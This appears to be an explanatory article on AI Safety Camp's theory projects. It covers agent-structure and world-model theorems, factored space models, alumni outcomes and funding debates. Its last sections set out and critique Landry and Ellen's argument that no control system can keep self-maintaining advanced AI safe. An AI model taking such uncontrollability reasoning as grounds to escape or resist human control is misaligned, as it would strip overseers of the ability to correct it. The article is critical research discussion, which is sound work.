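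A giant look-up table that lists the next action for every possible sequence of observations would pass this filter. It could copy the best agent's choices without having a world model or planner. But the table would be enormous. If each observation is a single 0 or 1, there are about a million possible sequences after 20 steps and more than 10^30 after 100. Tracy's example was a system that adds pairs of ten-digit numbers. A table needs 10^20 entries, while the method taught in school fits into a short program. So the team added a second filter, which removes every policy whose description is longer than some bound n. The bound must be large enough to keep at least one real agent, or no policy that performs well would remain.

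Finally, the team wanted a score for agent structure, from 0 for a look-up table to 1 for an ideal agent. They hoped to find a function ε(t, δ, n) such that every policy that passes both filters scores at least 1 − ε. For example, if ε were 0.1 for a network's size, running time and performance, that network would have to score at least 0.9. Ideally, ε would shrink to zero as the policies run for longer and come closer to perfect performance.

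The team listed which definitions a precise statement of such a theorem would need, but did not prove one. Altair wrote that they didn't have a conjecture either, because a conjecture must be a precise statement that is true or false, and they had not defined the structure score, the performance measure or the two classes.

Even so, the outline shows how strong the claim would be. A fixed bound n allows only finitely many programs. If even one of them performed ideally in the long run but scored only 0.8 for agent structure, ε could never fall below 0.2.

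Alex Flint had already described a plausible candidate in reply to Wentworth. Flint's program starts with some plan, samples many possible models of the world, and adjusts the plan slightly to suit each one, giving more weight to models that fit the evidence. It then repeats this. In the long run it reaches the same plan as an agent that first works out what it believes and then plans. But its memory never contains a model of what it believes overall, and someone reading its code might not be able to tell which part is modelling and which is planning.

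Altair's length bound would not obviously exclude this program, which is short but slow. Flint suggested that a more interesting theorem would show that the most computationally efficient agents keep modelling and planning separate. Another option is to define agent structure broadly enough to include planners that mix the two, but then researchers would learn much less from a high score about what to look for inside a network.

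Flint and others also listed things that steer the world without planning, such as a virus that makes millions of people cough. Wentworth replied that he had meant to require robustness, and that a virus isn't robust because immunity or a vaccine can stop it. Requiring robustness is sensible, but Wentworth also said that a disproof should show that nothing basically like the claim is true. Under that standard, defenders can answer almost any single counterexample by adjusting the claim.

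Tracy used a very small case to examine what a system's behaviour can establish about its internal structure. The system faces two buttons, one of which raises a number, and it doesn't know which. If it always brings the number to the same target, whatever the starting value and whichever button works, and it is reasonably small, it must have a memory, because it has to remember what the buttons do. It doesn't need a planner, because once it knows the right button, it can follow the rule "if the number is too low, press that one".

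A commenter on Tracy's post argued that behaviour alone never determines what structure is inside a system. A box with a button and a wire might contain a simple switch, or a radio that signals a nearby circuit, which does some computation and then signals the box to turn on the current. Tracy answered that size and response time can narrow the possibilities. So the inference needs some facts about the inside, which is also why the team's outline needs something like the length bound.

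Dovetail, Altair's research group, has continued the project. Its *Agent structure problem* considers the idea that systems which perform reliably in many environments have agent structure. If this is mostly true, developers could use a network's performance in training to bound how agentic it is. If it is false, some systems perform reliably without that structure, and Dovetail argues that these would be less dangerous. The second argument is weaker, because a system that reliably steers the world towards a bad outcome is dangerous whatever its internal structure, and a system without a planner is safer only if it is worse at finding new ways around obstacles.

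### What capable agents must know

Researchers outside the camp have proved theorems about one of the three components, the world model. In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it keeps making nearly optimal decisions across a wide enough range of changes to that environment. Their main result assumes that the agent is told what has changed, and that its decision affects its payoff but not the other relevant variables. A doctor making a diagnosis fits these assumptions better than a robot moving objects.

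In 2025 Richens and colleagues proved a related result for agents that do act on their surroundings. The result applies when the environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and its rules don't change. The agent must also be able to pursue long sequences of goals with a success rate not too far below the best possible.

The proof extracts a model from the agent's choices. Suppose an action opens a door 30% of the time. An experimenter asks the agent to choose between two goals for 100 attempts, "the door opens at most k times" and "the door opens more than k times", and the agent's first move shows which it chose. A good agent chooses "more than k" when k is 10 and "at most k" when k is 50. It switches when k is around 30, which reveals the probability. Longer goals give more accurate estimates, and an agent that only handles one-step goals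 need not have a model at all.

These are theorems, which the AISC9 team never reached, but they don't show whether a goal appears in an agent's internal structure. The experimenter looks only at choices, so a giant look-up table that made the same choices would yield the same model. The theorem therefore shows that the policy contains the information in a world model, but not that any part of the system stores it separately or plans with it. It also doesn't show how an agent represents its values, because the experimenter supplies the goals.

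### Describing the same thing at several levels

A world model or planner inside a neural network would be a high-level description of something that can also be described at a low level, by millions of numbers. The low-level description completely determines the high-level one. Causal graphs, the standard diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects, handle such exact relationships badly.

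No causal graph of temperature in Celsius, temperature in Fahrenheit and ice cream sales shows exactly the independences that hold among these three variables. If you know the Celsius temperature, the Fahrenheit temperature tells you nothing more about sales, so the graph should have no direct link between Fahrenheit and sales. The same reasoning rules out a direct link between Celsius and sales. Without either link, the graph would show sales as unrelated to temperature, when in fact they are related.

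Factored space models, which grew out of Garrabrant's work on finite factored sets, start from independent factors instead of arrows. With two dice, the factors are the two rolls, and every other variable is a function of them. Whether the first die is even depends only on the first roll, whether the second is above three depends only on the second, and the total depends on both. Two variables are structurally independent if they share no factors. The first two variables share none, so they stay independent however the dice are loaded, as long as neither die affects the other. The total shares a factor with each of them, so it isn't structurally independent of either.

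Matthias G. Mayer and coauthors proved that variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent under every probability distribution that keeps the factors independent. The result also holds when some other variable is already known. A model can include both the exact roll and the coarser fact of whether it is even, since both are functions of the same factor. The framework also gives variables an order called structural time. The first roll comes before the total, because the total depends on everything the roll depends on and more.

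Mayer published the theorem in December 2024, a month before his AISC10 project began, so it isn't a result of the camp. According to the project plan, his team wanted to apply the framework to embedded agency, to interventions that change a variable from outside, and to working out the order of variables efficiently. In its summary after the project, AI Safety Camp described the team's purpose as advancing the theory to help people design interpretable AI systems, but reported no new theorem or application.

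## What became of participants and whether the projects were worth running

Several theory teams never reached the theorem or experiments they had planned. That matters less if the camp is mainly a training programme, as its organisers say. A project can fail as research and still be worth running if it brings people into AI safety who would otherwise have stayed out, or helps participants do better work afterwards.

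### Where members of the theory teams went

Lucius Bushnaq gives the camp a lot of credit. At AISC6, in 2022, Bushnaq worked on why selection produces modular systems. By January 2024 Bushnaq was at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, on a team that studies the inner workings of neural networks. In a comment on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (Remmelt and Linsefors, 2024), the organisers' appeal for money, Bushnaq wrote that the camp project was more or less continuing at Apollo. Bushnaq also thought a career in safety research might well never have happened without the camp. Bushnaq had given the camp €5,000, which suggests the praise was sincere.

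Alfred Harwood moved into theory from physics after a doctorate on feedback loops in quantum mechanics. He joined Alex Altair's AISC9 team in January 2024 and became interested in agent foundations. By 2025 he was a contributor to Altair's research group, Dovetail, according to its *Contributors* page. The page also lists Dalcy Ku, who was on Matthias Mayer's AISC10 team.

Benjamin Kolb took part in three editions in a row and moved from theory towards experiments. By the third, he led the team that compared soft optimisation methods in practice. According to AI Safety Camp, two members of Abram Demski's AISC10 team, Norman Hsia and Roman Malov, kept meeting Demski regularly after the project.

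The camp probably made less difference to Adam Shimi, who was already working on goal-directedness before AISC4. Remmelt Ellen, one of the organisers, thinks Shimi would have written about as many posts without it. Shimi later started Refine, a programme for conceptual alignment research. Linda Linsefors, a coauthor of the AISC1 team's paper, had initiated the camp, so her interest in the field came before it. She returned to research after organising several editions, according to a later AI Safety Camp appeal for donations.

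Harwood, Hsia and Malov all kept working on theory with the person who had led their project. A lead with a long-running agenda gives newcomers a way to continue after the three-month camp ends. But people who try theory and then return to their old jobs don't appear on a research group's website, so we can't tell from these three careers how often the camp changes someone's career.

### Counting new researchers

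In 2024 Arb Research, which the organisers had commissioned, studied what became of participants. It surveyed people from all editions, and 24 of them, about 10%, replied. It also looked up the careers of 101 people who attended AISC4 to AISC6. Those editions were all online and long enough ago for later work to have appeared.

Twenty-one of the 101 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting their camp project or its follow-ups. Arb then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people (7.9%) who plausibly changed course towards AI safety. In the survey, four of the 24 said the camp had been pivotal, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. If none of the non-respondents changed course, the rate would be 4 out of 249, or 1.6%. Arb settled on an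 estimate of 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

The cost estimate follows from that range:

cost per new researcher = annual budget / (participants × share who become researchers)

Arb assumed 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000. The small budget with a 5% rate gives $12,000 per researcher, and the large budget with a 10% rate gives $30,000. The organisers quoted these two middle cases in their appeal. The full range is $6,000 to $60,000. At the survey's lowest rate, 1.6%, the cost would be between $37,500 and $187,500.

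Arb compared its estimate with the Long-Term Future Fund's grants to people training in AI safety, which average $53,000 a year. This comparison makes the camp look better than it should, because someone who has spent three months on a part-time project may still need the year of training.

The bigger weakness is that Arb had no comparison group. The camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so some of the eight would probably have published anyway. Applicants the camp narrowly rejected would have made a useful comparison. Arb may also have missed people, because its rules excluded follow-up work on a camp project, which is how Bushnaq's career in the field began, and anyone with experience in AI, even if the camp had turned that person towards safety.

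Arb Research disclosed that its directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, were camp alumni with friends in the community. Sam Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers could comment before publication. Yagudin is also a coauthor, and the report names Leech as a typical example of the researchers the camp produces. These ties cast more doubt on the judgements, such as which eight of the 21 to keep, than on the raw counts.

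Arb did not judge the quality of anyone's research because it considered this too difficult. It also did not separate theory teams from the rest, and the numbers would have been too small to be informative. The goal-directedness team at AISC4 and the modularity team at AISC6 had seven members in total, so at a rate of 7.9% the expected number of new researchers is about 0.5.

### How much mentors helped

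Charlie Steiner, an independent alignment researcher, interviewed a sample of participants and mentors in early 2022. The participants liked working in a group on something that excited them, and many valued what they learned about themselves more than what they learned about AI. Steiner was surprised that they got little from their mentors. Most mentors did not put in a lot of hours, so their teams made their own decisions, and the mentors gave occasional advice and read the final report.

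Steiner interviewed nobody from AISC6, the edition in which mentors proposed the projects, so the interviews don't show whether it helps to have a mentor choose the topic. They do make the later switch to research leads look sensible, since a lead has to work on the project every week.

Steiner also thought that a short, fixed schedule suits projects that resemble engineering and discourages the false starts that conceptual work involves. The theory teams' experience fits this. The AISC1 team began its paper in early 2018 and presented it at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. Altair's team spent its project working out what it would need to define. Demski's team finished a paper, but had started from an existing draft.

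Closer supervision might produce more results, but Steiner saw two drawbacks. A good result would be weaker evidence of the participants' own ability, which matters to those hoping to impress an employer. The mentor and the team might also achieve just as much by working separately.

### The funding dispute of 2024

In January 2024 the organisers were running AISC9 without funding, and Remmelt and Linsefors announced that they would not run a tenth edition unfunded. They needed at least $28,000. In comments on the announcement, researchers and former participants argued about whether the camp deserved the money.

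Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason to refuse to fund the camp. Kwa expected the best applicants to choose MATS, a more prestigious full-time programme where established researchers mentor participants. Only two of the papers the camp listed were from 2022 or later, one in a second-tier journal and one at a workshop. Kwa was also uneasy about the camp's conceptual projects, because researchers have often struggled to choose useful directions in alignment without empirical evidence.

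Bushnaq replied that the list had only eight papers, so two recent ones were hardly a sign of decline. The AISC1 paper supports this reply, since a count two years after that camp would have missed it. But the reply doesn't address the worry about evidence. A beginner can learn from an experiment within days that an idea is wrong, but may keep using a bad definition until somebody finds a counterexample. Shimi's team depended on outside readers to find such problems, and a commenter found the flaw in Shimi's requirement for a minimum amount of training.

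Kwa also thought the AISC8 report on soft optimisation was slightly worse and slightly smaller in volume than a post Kwa had written on a related question. The post had taken nine person-weeks, and Kwa estimated that the report had taken 24. A team member put the figure at 12 to 15, and pointed out that the team were beginners who had spent much of that time learning the subject. This is one reader's opinion of one report, but few outsiders have judged a theory team's work so directly.

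Oliver Habryka had assessed the 2023 edition for the Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported earlier camps. Habryka thought the research leads were much weaker than in previous years, and that they mattered more now that the camp was organised around them. Only a small fraction of the teams seemed worth funding, so Habryka recommended against a grant. Habryka was forecasting from people and plans, before the teams had done any work. The assessment still weakens the case from Arb's numbers, because the 101 people Arb tracked had all attended before the camp adopted research leads.

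Linsefors answered that anyone who thinks only programmes like MATS are worth running must believe both that only the most talented people matter and that those programmes never reject anyone worth accepting. She was unsure about the first and found the second absurd, since some camp participants later got into MATS. A part-time online programme can also take people who can't leave a job or a degree.

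Marius Hobbhahn, who attended AISC6, considered the camp less valuable than MATS but about 50 times cheaper. Linsefors put the cost per participant at $600 to $3,000 for the camp and guessed about $50,000 for MATS, which makes the camp 17 to 83 times cheaper. On those figures, the camp could be the better use of money even if it helped each participant only a small fraction as much.

Kwa's strongest point was that if a few people produce most of the valuable research, the cost of an average new researcher is of little use to funders, who should ask what the best alumni have achieved. Linsefors agreed that this was important. She wrote that the camp has some very successful alumni, but she was less certain how many of them would have succeeded without it.

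The dispute was also about how to choose projects. Linsefors accepted any project with a reasonable plan, a limited risk of harm and a lead who could explain, on consistent assumptions, how it might reduce the danger from AI. She thought there was a significant chance that nobody had yet thought of the solution to alignment, and that people find such ideas only if they can follow their own interests. That is a good argument for variety in theoretical work, where experts disagree about what is promising. It also means that some participants will spend three months on a bad idea, and one person from AISC8 told the organisers that they regretted joining. Linsefors answered that participants are adults who can read the plan and decide for themselves. Her answer is more convincing for a set of experiments than for a theoretical agenda, because a newcomer is badly placed to see what is wrong with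 the theory.

### Funding since then

AI Safety Camp found enough money to run AISC10 in 2025 and AISC11 in 2026. For AISC11, it planned stipends of $1,000 for team members and $1,500 for leads, but only for those who said the money would help their work. Robert Kralisch, who coordinates the research projects, accepted 19 of the 31 proposals he evaluated, so selection was still broad.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme, offered to match donations up to $110,000. AI Safety Camp later wrote that $50,000 of the match was still available until 31 March 2026. For AISC12, it asked for $126,000 to cover basic costs, or up to $180,000 to hire another organiser as well.

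Theorists can also get money without going through the camp. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists recommended grants of $165,000 and $79,000 from the investor Jaan Tallinn to the Agent Foundations Field Network. One project linked to the camp, Ellen's work with Anders Sandberg on whether advanced AI is controllable, received $305,000 in grants, according to AI Safety Camp. That is more than twice the basic cost of running an edition of the camp. The project is also the most contested theory work the camp has hosted.

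### The argument that nobody can keep advanced AI safe

The argument comes from Forrest Landry, and Ellen has developed and promoted it. It is about fully autonomous AI that maintains itself, and it has four main premises:

1. Such an AI consists of a great many parts, in hardware and software, which it keeps repairing and replacing.
2. The parts affect each other and their surroundings in many ways. Parts whose effects happen to help them last or spread become more common, as in biological evolution, even if nobody intends it.
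3. Machines need different conditions from those that people need to live, so over time this selection makes the world deadly for people.
4. No control system, including one built into the AI, can detect and correct enough of these effects to prevent this.

Ellen calls the process described in the second and third premises "substrate-needs convergence". The fourth premise is the most disputed. Ellen defends it by arguing that a more intelligent system needs more parts, and that the number of ways parts can interact grows faster than the number of parts. For example, ten parts form 45 pairs, and 1,000 parts form 499,500. If each part gives the system enough capacity to monitor ten pairs, a system with ten parts can monitor every pair, but one with 1,000 parts can monitor only 2% of them.

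Bushnaq argued with Ellen about this during AISC6. By Ellen's account, Bushnaq thought a superintelligent AI would be powerful enough to control whatever effects evolution might select for. Ellen replied that making the AI more capable also adds parts, which widens the gap. Ellen also rejected objections from Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, because they treated the AI as a collection of internal agents that one can track.

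In replying to Bushnaq, Ellen assumes that controlling a system requires tracking every interaction in it, but often it doesn't. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without tracking air molecules. An AI could compare every copy of its software with the original and delete any that differed, which would remove much of the variation that selection needs. This wouldn't catch every physical side effect of the hardware, so it doesn't refute the argument. But Landry and Ellen would have to show that such methods can't catch the deadly effects, and they can't show that by counting interactions. The argument also needs a timescale, because a process that takes ten thousand years calls for different policies from one that takes ten.

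Much of the public discussion has been about whether the argument deserves attention. Kwa, who admitted to not understanding the argument, was at least 90% sure that Landry's writing was "crankery" and quoted a similar remark by Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. Ellen complained that critics were relying on first impressions, and pointed out that Landry had received $170,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and that Sandberg had spent six hours discussing the argument in depth. Ellen conceded that some of the posts were not polished enough to share. The grant and the dismissive remarks are not evidence about the argument's premises, and Sandberg's six hours show only that he thought it worth examining.

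Linsefors, who believes alignment is probably possible, wrote that Ellen's view mattered little for the rest of the camp, because each organiser chose projects independently and most of the projects were in her half of the programme.

The AISC10 team tried to make the fourth premise precise. Sandberg led the research, Landry supervised, and Ellen managed a team that included Thibaud Veron and Aybars Kocoglu. They started from Landry's "hashiness model", a simplified model meant to show the gap between the effects an AI can have and those a control system can correct. They wanted to find out which features of a system determine how hard it is to control.

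Its other question was how fast the resources needed for control grow as a system gets larger. If they grow in proportion to its size, setting aside a fixed share of the system's capacity is always enough, which could undermine Ellen's argument. If they double with each added part, ten more parts require 1,024 times as much, and control soon becomes impractical. If they jump suddenly at some size, tests on smaller systems would not reveal the jump in advance. Either of the last two results would support the argument, but only for AI systems that resemble the model, and the second and third premises would remain unproved.
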